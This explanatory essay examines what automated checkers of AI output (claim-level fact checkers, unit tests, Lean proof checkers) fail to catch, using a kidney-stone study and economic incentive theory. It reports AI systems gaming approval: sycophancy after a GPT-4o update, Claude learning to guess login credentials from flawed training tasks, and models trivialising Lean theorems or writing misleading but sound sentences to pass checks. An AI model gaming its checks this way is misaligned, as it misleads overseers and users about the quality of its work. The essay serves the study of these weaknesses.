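# What automated checkers miss in AI work: omissions, framing and poorly chosen conclusions

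## How AI work is checked and approved

Automated checkers are programs that judge the output of an AI system so that a person does not have to inspect all of it. Some split a written answer into separate factual statements and look each one up. Others run code against tests or check each step of a mathematical proof. Developers use the scores to report how good a finished system is and, during training, to teach a system what to produce.

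Every checker scores some aspects of the work and leaves out others, and these gaps differ between checkers. A program that looks up facts doesn't check which facts were chosen. If a summary of a drug trial contains twenty accurate sentences but omits the liver damage that ended the trial early, the program will pass all twenty. A suite of code tests doesn't check whether anyone can read the code.

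### How models learn from approval

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to make it a useful assistant, largely by rewarding answers that a person or an automated system approves of. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers teach the model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

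*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way of collecting preferences in which an annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise contests, links these picks to scores. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Since the picks are the only data in this calculation, an error that annotators never notice doesn't lower an answer's score.

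Companies still collect human preferences between model outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on pre-release testing, lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's crowd workers. But human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers often use an LLM judge instead, a language model that they prompt to grade or criticise another model's output. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes this as the dominant way of evaluating models.

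When a judge returns only an overall grade, its reasons are hard to see. Many developers therefore have the judge mark a response against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for one task. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) describe the basic calculation as multiplying the response's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results. Models can also write the rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model turned the reference answer to each medical or scientific question into 7 to 20 items and labelled each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall.

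*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with yes-or-no marks, in which desired properties carry positive weights and undesired ones carry negative weights. Ignoring minus signs, the reward is the total weight of the desired properties present and the undesired ones absent, divided by the total of all the weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 3 for listing the warning signs of a heart attack, and −2 for naming a drug dose without a caution. A response that tells the reader to call an ambulance, skips the warning signs and names no dose earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. The model in training receives only this score from the judge.

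Some fields do not need a judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts rubrics with the rewards common in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the answer with a known solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) names the usual forms of these rewards: an exact match with the right answer or a set of tests the code must pass. The same answer then always receives the same reward, which no human annotator or LLM judge can guarantee.

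### Why approval is only a stand-in for quality

Annotators, judges, rubrics and test programs all measure something that usually accompanies good work, and training then optimises hard for that measurement. Typically, the reward model's score keeps climbing while actual quality improves for a time and then declines, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. The model does get better at what the reward measures, even on new questions, so it isn't just memorising answers. But the reward never quite matched what developers wanted. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

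Some of Lambert's examples are almost mechanical, such as models repeating rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score. In other, more social examples, models learn to agree with the user or to write long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone. In April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's chat models, the assistant told a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". Lambert's explanation is that preference data can give too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

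Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the measured reward but moves the model away from what the reward was meant to measure. *CARE* (2026) uses a working definition for rubrics in which a response hacks the rubric if it scores high but its true quality is substantially lower than that of a reference response with a similar score. The paper attributes such cases to loopholes in a criterion or the lack of any criterion for the behaviour in question. Mahmoud and colleagues add that the judge may wrongly credit a response with meeting a criterion. A better judge fixes only this last problem, because even a faultless judge has no reason to mark down a flaw that no criterion mentions.

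Program-based rewards are also proxies. Anthropic found that some of Claude's computer-use training tasks had accidentally rewarded it for guessing login credentials, and that it had started doing so in other computer-use tasks. The company audited the whole set and removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

Approval gaming is broader than reward hacking. It means winning a reviewer's approval by means other than doing good work, whether or not the model is being trained, and it need not be intentional. A model that writes long answers because annotators once favoured them is gaming approval, even if it has nothing like a plan to deceive.

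### Checking a text claim by claim

The most developed automated method for checking written answers is the claim-by-claim checker, a program that splits a text into single statements, checks each against evidence and adds up the results.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) argued in *FActScore* that a sentence is too large a unit to check. In their tests, ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed true and false ones. They broke biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and computed the share that Wikipedia supported. Wei and colleagues (2024) extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) restricted the check to claims that evidence could plausibly settle.

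The program first prompts a language model to list the verifiable claims in each sentence of the answer. It also shows the model up to three sentences before and one after, so that the model can replace "he" or "the company" with a name. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state, such as the founding of a firm in a certain year and place. The program excludes advice, opinions and figures of speech. In one test answer, it extracted no claim from a comparison of a plant pigment to a superhero's cape, whereas SAFE extracted the comparison and tried to verify it.

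Splitting a text into claims has no natural end, as Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains one claim about each state, but also the claim that California exists. Splitting can also remove context. A program might reduce a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles to the claim that John Smith supports government regulations, then find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and mark the accurate sentence as false.

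Next, the program sends each claim to Google as a search query and keeps the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. A language model then compares the claim with those results and gives a verdict. In principle, the evidence can support the claim, contradict it, or leave it open. When Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims this way, the annotators found support for 176, a contradiction for only 9, and no clear answer for 135. VeriScore therefore merges the last two groups into "unsupported". A low score from such a checker mostly means that the search found no confirmation, and doesn't show that the text is false.

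Finally the program adds up the verdicts. Write T for the number of claims in the answer and S for the number that the evidence supports. Factual precision, the share of checked claims with support, is

P = S/T.

FActScore stops there, and Min and colleagues are open about the consequence. A model can raise its precision by stating fewer facts, or by declining to answer, because the average covers only the prompts that the model responds to. (ChatGPT declined 14% of their requests for biographies, which they suspected had helped its score.) SAFE added a measure of quantity, recall at K:

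R = min(1, S/K).

K is the number of supported claims that counts as a full answer. Recall rises in proportion to S until S reaches K and then stays at 1. The combined score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either part is low:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if no claim has support.

With K = 40, an answer with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of about 0.62. A cautious answer with 5 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.125, so its F1@K is about 0.22. An answer with 60 claims, 48 of them supported, also has a precision of 0.8, but its recall is 1 and its F1@K is about 0.89.

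The score depends heavily on K, which evaluators choose. For each subject area, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted per response across all models. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of factual errors, cites SAFE results in which GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. The term "recall" also overstates what the formula measures. In statistics, recall usually means the share of relevant items that a search has found. Here no list of relevant facts exists, and S counts the supported claims in the answer regardless of which ones they are.

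VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer, according to *VeriFastScore* (2025). Such an answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, and checking it takes 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls. Researchers have since proposed faster and more careful variants, but the basic steps have stayed the same. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) still describes splitting, retrieving and verifying as the basis of existing methods for long texts, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with the newer model GPT-5, as its main measure. For *Stick to What You Know* (2026), researchers used one such pipeline both to build the training data and to evaluate the resulting models, so anything the pipeline fails to score is missing from both the training and the evaluation.

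### Checking by running the work

An execution-based checker evaluates work by running it. The most common kind is the unit test, a few lines of code that call one part of a program with a known input and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose a model has to write a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. One test calls the function with 1900, for which the right answer is "false", because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. A function that only checks for divisibility by four returns "true" and fails the test. In training, the test outcome becomes the reward. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) extends its method from mathematics to code by replacing the verifier with unit-test execution and keeping the rest of the set-up the same.

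Automated tests check code only on the inputs that somebody thought to test. A leap-year function that excludes every year divisible by 100 passes the test for 1900 but gives the wrong answer for 2000.

A proof checker removes that weakness. Lean, a widely used one, requires the author to write both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. For the statement that the sum of any two even numbers is even, the formal version defines a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself. The proof takes two even numbers, writes them as a + a and b + b, and rearranges their sum into (a + b) + (a + b), which has the required form. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier theorems by a permitted rule, and rejects the proof if any step does not. An accepted proof covers all even numbers, including those nobody would try. The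 program cannot confirm that the formal statement expresses the question somebody wanted answered.

### Errors made of correct parts

Three kinds of error can remain even when every part of the work is correct when checked on its own. An omission leaves out a fact that would have changed what a reasonable reader concludes or does. Misleading framing orders, emphasises or words true statements in a way that leads the reader to a false belief. A poorly chosen conclusion is a conclusion or recommendation that the evidence does not favour, even though each step leading to it passes inspection.

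The summary of the drug trial could have any of these problems. Leaving out the liver damage would be an omission. If the risk of a stroke fell from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, saying that the drug halves the risk would be true but misleadingly framed. If the summary reported every trial correctly but recommended the drug over a cheaper one that did just as well, its conclusion would be poorly chosen.

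The definition of an omission is fairly strict, as a case from Anthropic shows. Before publishing its system card, the company had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the chapter on the new model's behaviour with internal discussions. The figures that the reviewing model spot-checked matched the underlying data, and it wrote that its reservations "concern selection rather than accuracy". The draft did not mention one borderline test result, and its list of blind spots in the testing left out some that staff had identified. The reviewing model judged that none of this amounted to a material misrepresentation, and Anthropic agreed with its broad conclusions. If they are right, the draft had gaps but no omissions in the strict sense. The reviewing model could find these gaps because it had access to the source material, which a program that checked only the draft's own sentences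 would lack.

### A larger share or a larger amount

Training that penalises the errors checkers can find may concentrate approval gaming in the aspects of the work they don't check. This could mean that those aspects account for a larger share of the remaining errors, or that they contain more errors than before. People easily confuse the two, but the share can rise even if the number of errors doesn't.

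Suppose a batch of work contains 100 errors, of which a checker can detect 80, and using the checker removes 72. The remaining 28 errors are 8 that the checker can detect and 20 that it can't. Those 20 have gone from 20% of all errors to 71%, although their number hasn't changed. In displacement, by contrast, penalising one kind of error causes more of another kind, so the number of undetectable errors would rise above 20.

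| What happens | Checkable errors | Unchecked errors | Unchecked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the checker | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Checker removes 72, the rest stays the same | 8 | 20 | 71% |
| Checker removes 72, unchecked errors grow | 8 | 30 | 79% |
| Checker removes 72, unchecked errors shrink | 8 | 10 | 56% |

In the last row, the work has improved in every respect, yet the unchecked share has nearly tripled. A checker that caught every error of the types it covers would raise that share to 100% however the model behaved, so a high share is not evidence of displacement.

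The share of unchecked errors still matters to reviewers of work that has passed its checks, because it indicates where the remaining errors are and where an hour of reading will find the most. The number of unchecked errors matters to people who design the training, because an increase would mean that the penalty does some harm along with its good. To detect an increase, they need to compare the number of unchecked errors on the same tasks with and without the penalty. A person or some other method outside the checker has to count the errors. The comparison also has to allow for length, because a model that starts writing answers twice as long may leave out or distort more per answer without doing so more often per page.

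## What claim checks and test runs leave out

A claim-by-claim checker scores a text by judging each claim and counting the verdicts. A test suite scores a program in much the same way, by counting passes and failures. Changes that don't alter any of these results don't alter the score, though they can affect which facts a report includes, what order they come in and what it recommends.

### A report without a false sentence

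*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared several treatments for kidney stones. One group of 350 patients had open surgery (treatment A). Another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later. Treatment A succeeded in 273 patients and treatment B in 289.

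B looks better, until one splits the patients by the size of their stones.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

A did better with small stones and better with large ones, yet worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It arises here because large stones are harder to treat and doctors mostly used A for them. Three-quarters of A's patients had large stones, against fewer than a quarter of B's. To correct for this, one can estimate how each treatment would have done with all 700 patients, of whom 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones:

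A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% ≈ 83%

B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% ≈ 78%

The two treatments have swapped scores. (The calculation assumes that nothing except stone size made one group harder to treat than the other.)

Suppose a hospital asks an AI model which of these two treatments to prefer. The model's report gives the size of each group, the definition of success and the two totals. It states that B succeeded more often than A and recommends B.

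A claim-by-claim checker would find about six factual claims here, all supported by the published study, so factual precision is 1. The recommendation doesn't affect the score, because programs such as VeriScore don't extract advice as claims. An execution-based checker does no better, because re-running the model's analysis script gives 78% and 83% again, and a unit test that compares the output with 273/350 and 289/350 passes.

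The report still contains all three kinds of error. It omits the split by stone size, and a reader who saw that split would stop believing that B works better. Its framing is misleading because "succeeded more often" compares the totals as if both treatments had been given to the same sort of patient. Its conclusion is poorly chosen because the success rates, if anything, favour A. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, including the difference in totals that the report relies on.

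A report could have defended recommending B on cost. Charig and colleagues put B's cost to the health service at £1,861, against £3,500 for A. This report gave a different reason, and would mislead a hospital that mainly wanted to get rid of the stones.

### Why the score does not move

Factual precision is the share of a text's claims that have support, so shuffling the sentences shouldn't change it. In practice the score can change slightly, because the program uses neighbouring sentences to work out what pronouns refer to. A checker can check an order of events or a cause that the text states outright, such as "the breakup followed the assault", but it misses one that the text only implies.

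If S of a text's T claims have support, deleting a supported claim changes precision from S/T to (S − 1)/(T − 1). If every claim has support, precision stays at 1. Otherwise it falls a little, for example from 18/20 (0.900) to 17/19 (0.895). The effect is the same whichever supported claim is deleted, so removing liver damage from the summary of a drug trial changes precision exactly as much as removing the manufacturer's name.

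Removing a true claim that the search couldn't confirm raises precision from 18/20 to 18/19, or from 0.9 to 0.947. Adding true claims can likewise lower it. The kidney-stone study's abstract gives the totals but not the split by stone size. If a checker's search returned only the abstract, adding the four figures for small and large stones would lower the kidney-stone report's precision from 1 (six of six claims supported) to 0.6 (six of ten), even though the report is misleading without them.

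Recall at K doesn't fix this, because it counts how many supported facts appear, not which ones. If K is 10, a report that makes ten claims, all supported, but leaves out the bad news has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is 1. A fuller report makes 12 claims, including the bad news, and the search supports 11 of them. Its recall is also 1, but its precision is 11/12, so its F1@K is about 0.96. The fuller report scores lower because the search couldn't confirm one of its claims, even though the first report omits the bad news.

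A writer who drops an unwelcome fact can also keep the number of claims the same by adding another true sentence, even an irrelevant one. This works because the usual metrics credit any supported claim, as Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

A better formula for combining the verdicts would help only in part. It could give important claims more weight, so that padding a report with trivia no longer raised its score. But it couldn't account for a claim missing from the text, because that claim has no verdict to weight.

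### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested the point about order with a benchmark called MontageLie. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries and the long texts they summarize, about half of them books and half transcripts of television series. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, broke each summary into a chronological list of events, which the researchers shuffled by a controlled amount. The model then wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time, and was told that each new event happens after everything already in the text.

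They measured the shuffling by the share of pairs of events that end up in the wrong order. In the lies that were easiest to spot, this share was 80% to 90%. In the hardest, it was 5% to 15%, so a story of ten events, which has 45 pairs, would have only three to six pairs reversed.

Reversing the order of two events can be enough to mislead. In one story, Mike is violent towards Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so the violence looks like Mike's reaction to it and part of the blame moves to Amy. Annotators examined 200 of the lies and found the core events intact in at least 98% at every level of difficulty, and the meaning changed in at least 96%.

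Zheng and colleagues scored each evaluator by its AUC, which is roughly the chance that it rates an accurate summary above a false one. Random guessing gives 50%.

| Evaluator | Unit it checks | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic fact | 50.45% |
| SummaC (two versions) | Sentence | 51.62% and 55.85% |
| AlignScore | Sentence | 56.63% |
| GPT-4o mini as a judge | Whole summary | 64.23% |

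The last row shows the best result for any existing evaluator, and even that fell to 58.57% on the hardest lies. (Zheng and colleagues built a checker that also compares the order of events, and it reached 65.25%.) FActScore did almost 14 points worse than the judge, and a difference between models can't explain the gap because both ran on GPT-4o mini in this test. The same model did better when given the whole summary than when given one fact at a time.

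All of these models are old. A current model that reads the source and the whole summary might catch far more of the lies, and we can't tell much from the 64.23% about how well it would do. A better model wouldn't improve the FActScore result, though. An accurate summary and its shuffled version contain the same events, so a perfect fact-checker would give the same verdicts on both, and the score would be exactly 50%. To do better, the checker would have to extract claims about which event came first. It would then be checking how facts relate to each other, which checking them separately leaves out.

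The lies in MontageLie are artificial retellings of the plots of books and television dramas. The benchmark therefore shows that the blind spot exists, but not how often AI systems reorder true facts when they write reports for people.

### Sound claims that mislead

Some fact-checking systems use a stricter method than searching for support. They translate a claim into formal logic and test whether it follows from established facts. A claim that follows by valid steps from true premises is sound. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 works on formal methods for fact-checking and related problems, and they accept that a sound claim can still mislead. Readers routinely infer more from a sentence than it logically implies, and a test for soundness doesn't check those extra inferences. Kekatos and colleagues consider this a limit of formal methods because professional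 fact-checkers have to catch claims that are technically true but misleading.

*Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that a conclusion can follow logically from true facts and still mislead readers. Suppose a system has established that tariffs for France will go up by 10%. It can validly conclude that tariffs will go up for France or for some other European countries, because adding any alternative with "or" keeps a true statement true. A reader will think that other countries may face a rise, for which there is no evidence. The system can also conclude that a rise for France is possible, which is true but suggests doubt about something certain. It is equally valid to conclude that "if interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", from which most people would infer that lower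 interest rates would prevent the rise.

These sentences are rather contrived, and Chan and colleagues consider the objection that people who want to deceive don't need them, since a simple false statement is often more persuasive. They answer that a language model could be different. If training rewarded a model for getting past a logic-based filter, it might learn to write formally sound sentences that still leave readers with a false belief. They offer no experimental evidence for this. Their case that readers draw the unwarranted inferences is much stronger and rests on earlier work in linguistics and cognitive science.

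Another objection is that the system could show users its chain of reasoning and let them judge. Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read it. Even if they did, a chain of valid steps wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reader forms the false belief after the last step.

Kekatos and colleagues think the objection to soundness is weaker for arithmetic claims. They cite VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. That is a good result for catching wrong numbers, but it doesn't help with the kidney-stone report, where the numbers are correct (289 out of 350 is 83%).

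The report is a better example of what Kekatos and colleagues, in the same survey, call recontextualisation. Their examples are an authentic photograph from a different event, a genuine quotation without its qualifying sentence, and a real statistic attached to the wrong population. Each item is genuine, so a check on the item alone will pass it. The 83% comes from a group in which 77% of patients had small stones, but the report presents it as a guide to treating kidney stones in general.

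### Behaviour that no test exercises

A program with 20 independent on-off settings can be configured in more than a million ways, and a test suite may try a few dozen. Two programs that give the same output on every tested input get the same score, even if one fails on every other input.

A script that analyses the kidney-stone study could pass its tests and still give the wrong success rate. Besides the patients in the table, the study included 24 who had both treatment B and shock-wave therapy. Charig and colleagues reported them separately, with success in 15 cases. A script that finds the patients for treatment B by searching each record for "percutaneous nephrolithotomy" would include these 24 and report 304 successes in 374 patients, or 81% instead of 83%. It would still pass tests that use a few invented patients who each had a single treatment. Running it a second time on the real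 data wouldn't reveal the error, because it would return 81% again.

Adding one test patient with two treatments would expose the mistake, so people can catch this kind of error if somebody thinks of the case. Tests are less likely to reveal the missing split by stone size. A script that computes the two totals as its author intended has no bug, and no input will make it fail. The mistake was deciding that the totals were what the hospital needed.

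### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal theorem matches the original problem in English. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its English wording to a reported score and finds that Lean gives mathematical certainty at just one point, where it confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement.

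*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with two plausible-looking but wrong Lean translations of the extreme value theorem. In one form, the theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the interval from 0 to 1, including both ends) reaches a maximum there. One translation omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false, because a function has no maximum on an empty set. The other mixes up the order of "for every" and "there exists", so it says only that for each point in the set, some point in the set has a value at least as high. That is trivially true, since one can pick the same point again, and it doesn't imply that the function has a maximum.

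When a theorem is misstated in Lean, a false version does less harm than a trivial one, because nobody can prove the false version and someone will eventually ask why. The trivial version has a very short proof that Lean accepts, and the result carries the name of a serious theorem. If a model writes both the statement and the proof, and is rewarded only when Lean accepts the proof, it can earn the reward with little effort by making the statement easier to prove.

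In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), the model's instructions for such translations describe wrong, empty or trivially true statements as the most common failure. They forbid the model to weaken the claim, choose conditions that nothing can satisfy, or build the conclusion into a definition. In Lean, the keyword "sorry" marks a missing proof, and the instructions add that "a faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem".

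Misstated theorems are also common where nobody is trying to cheat. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of five well-known Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a mechanical certificate of an error, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. These numbers aren't an error rate, because the versions overlap and many warnings may be harmless.

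Some of the faults come from Lean's conventions. Its natural numbers cannot be negative, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. One problem required that no number smaller than N be a period of a certain sequence. The translator forgot to exclude zero, which trivially counts as a period, so no sequence could meet the condition, and anything can be proved from a condition that nothing can meet. Other faults made true theorems unprovable. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that correcting the statements could therefore raise or lower a system's score.

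Expert review reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, where every contribution needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. The project has still had to correct 291 misstatements. AI systems found some of the remaining errors by proving the misstated versions false. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, ran their theorem-proving system on 236 of the collection's open targets and settled eight of them. During this work, the system produced a short disproof of the collection's version of the Poincaré conjecture, a result Grigori Perelman had proved two decades earlier. Lean correctly accepted the disproof, because the collection's version omitted one of the conjecture's conditions and was false.

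Sometimes a question is too vague to have a single correct formal statement. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a case in which the first AI proof settled one reading of the problem, but the wording on the website that lists Erdős's problems was loose and nobody was sure he had meant that reading. GPT-5.2 Pro extended the argument to cover the agreed version only after people on the site's forum had settled what the problem was. Until then, knowing that the proof was valid was not enough to determine whether the problem was solved. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) likewise notes that proving a weakened statement does not by itself settle the conjecture mathematicians had in mind.

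Fact-checkers who translate claims into logic run the same risk. Kekatos and colleagues call the result a "confidently wrong certificate" and consider it worse than no certificate, because it will pass scrutiny that a bare prediction would fail.

### Where a standard exists

A checker needs a standard from outside the text for what should be there before it can notice that something is missing. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds what a news article omits by searching other articles on related topics from the preceding days. This works only if someone else has reported the missing fact.

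No simple rule can replace such a standard. A rule that every comparison of treatments must split the patients into groups would have caught the problem in the kidney-stone report, but splitting can also mislead. Suppose the groups were patients with and without complications after the operation. If one treatment works better largely because it causes fewer complications, comparing patients within each group hides part of its advantage, and the totals are the better guide. The same table of numbers could come from either situation. Splitting by stone size is right because the stones had their size before anyone chose a treatment, which is medical knowledge that the percentages don't contain.

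Part of the gap is structural. Better checking of separate claims will not reveal a missing claim or an implied order, and no proof checker can confirm from the proof alone that the theorem is the one somebody wanted. The lack of a standard, by contrast, affects only some tasks. In MontageLie, the source text fixes the order of events. A clinical trial often has a protocol that lists, before the first patient arrives, which results the researchers will report. Kekatos and colleagues propose that a checker could guarantee it had considered every relevant document in a declared set of sources, though they think nobody could guarantee this for the open web.

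Mathematics has gone furthest in this direction. When OpenAI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, its Lean version used the statement already in the public collection, with only technical changes. *Formal Conjectures* presents this as one of the benefits of writing and vetting statements in advance. A prover that must use someone else's statement can't make the problem easier by rewording it, although it can still benefit from a mistake that the reviewers missed.

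The hospital could do something similar and list in advance what any comparison of kidney-stone treatments must report. If the list included stone size, a program could reject the report that gave only the totals. But the same study also covered shock-wave therapy alone, which succeeded in 92% of 328 patients and cost £1,789, less than either A or B. A report that omitted it would pass unless whoever wrote the list had thought to include other treatments.

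## The view that gaming gathers in what is left unchecked

When a hospital lists in advance what a report must contain, it also reveals what it won't check. A writer who wants approval and has limited time will spend most of that time on the listed items. Economists made this argument about employees long before anyone applied it to language models. It is the main theoretical reason to expect approval gaming to concentrate in the unchecked remainder, the aspects of quality that a given checker doesn't score.

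### Paying for the part that can be measured

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't cover, and focus on the basic skills that were tested. In earlier theory, incentive pay made people work harder and shared risk. When a job has several parts, incentive pay also shifts workers' attention from one part to another.

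Suppose a test measures basic skills and nothing measures higher-order thinking. Let B₁ be the value of one more unit of effort on basic skills and B₂ the value of one more unit on thinking. Let s be the amount of effort on thinking that disappears when effort on basic skills rises by one unit. If the test is free of error, the best bonus per unit is

B₁ − sB₂,

the value of the extra basic skills minus the value of what they crowd out. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and s = 0.5, the bonus should be 6. With B₂ = 12 and s = 1, the formula gives −2. A teacher could easily earn a bonus for low scores, so the school does best to pay no bonus at all. But s can also be negative. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, a bonus for the first increases both, and it should be larger than B₁.

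Holmstrom and Milgrom model a building contractor who can shift effort freely between finishing on time and attending to detail. The homeowner can measure only whether the work finishes on time, but a house built with no attention to detail is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract pays a fixed sum. A fixed sum works only because they assume that people do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

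They also suggest splitting the job. One worker takes the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong incentives, while another takes the rest and gets weak ones.

### An agent with limited effort

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives an early and much harsher version of this view for AI. It considers a system that maximises a measure covering only some of the attributes people value, and proves that if this process converges, every attribute outside the measure falls to its minimum.

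Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow the agent some concern for what nobody measures. (An agent here is any AI system whose behaviour training has shaped.) They start from four assumptions that they think no alignment researcher could deny:

- The work has at least two qualities, such as accuracy and completeness.
- The evaluation captures less than all of them.
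- The agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has a limited amount of effort, such as computation, to divide among the qualities.

They also assume that more effort always improves a quality, but by less and less.

Each quality has a true value w to the developer, and each checked quality also has a weight r in the reward. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then divides its effort as if each quality had this effective weight:

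checked quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

unchecked quality: (1 − λ)w

The words "as if" matter, because the agent needn't calculate anything or have any intention. Its behaviour only has to fit the formula.

Wang and Huang compare the agent's division of effort with the one that would be best for the developer. Their main proposition is that the agent never puts more effort into an unchecked quality than the best division does, and puts in strictly less if both divisions give that quality some effort. The total value of the work is therefore below the best possible.

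The proof uses the ratio of effective weight to true weight, which is 1 − λ for every unchecked quality and higher for every checked one. Suppose an unchecked quality received more effort than in the best division. Because returns diminish, the last bit of effort spent there would achieve less than it does in the best division. The agent would spend it there only if the last bit of effort achieved less on every other quality too. Every other quality would then also have to receive more effort than in the best division, which is impossible because the total effort is fixed.

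A small example shows how large the effect can be. An agent divides one unit of effort among three qualities, each with a true value of 1 per unit of quality, and the quality achieved is the square root of the effort spent on it. The reward weight is 1 and λ is 0.8, so a checked quality has an effective weight of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 and an unchecked one has 0.2. Because of the square root, the agent's effort on each quality is proportional to the square of its effective weight. If one quality is checked, the squares are 1, 0.04 and 0.04, so each unchecked quality gets 0.04/1.08, or 3.7%, of the effort.

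| Qualities checked | Effort on each checked quality | Effort on each unchecked quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 33.3% | 1.73 |
| 1 | 92.6% | 3.7% | 1.35 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 2.0% | 1.54 |
| 3 | 33.3% | – | 1.73 |

When the checks cover two qualities instead of one, effort on the last unchecked quality falls from 3.7% to 2.0%. Neglect of that quality therefore grows in absolute terms, not just as a share of a smaller total. The total value of the work still rises from 1.35 to 1.54, because the newly checked quality gains far more than the other two lose. A developer who judged the second check only by its effect on the last quality would remove it and make the work worse.

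The fall doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Under Wang and Huang's assumptions, checking one more quality raises its effective weight and leaves the other weights unchanged, so effort shifts to it from all the other qualities.

The top row of the table looks absurd because an agent with no checks does perfect work. Wang and Huang's model assumes that the agent has one unit of effort whatever happens. Like the contractor on a fixed wage, the agent has no reward to distort its priorities, so it divides that unit exactly as the developer would like. The model covers only how a reward divides effort, but real training also gives a language model skills it wouldn't otherwise have, so the result isn't evidence that a developer would be better off with no checks.

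### How far the theorem reaches

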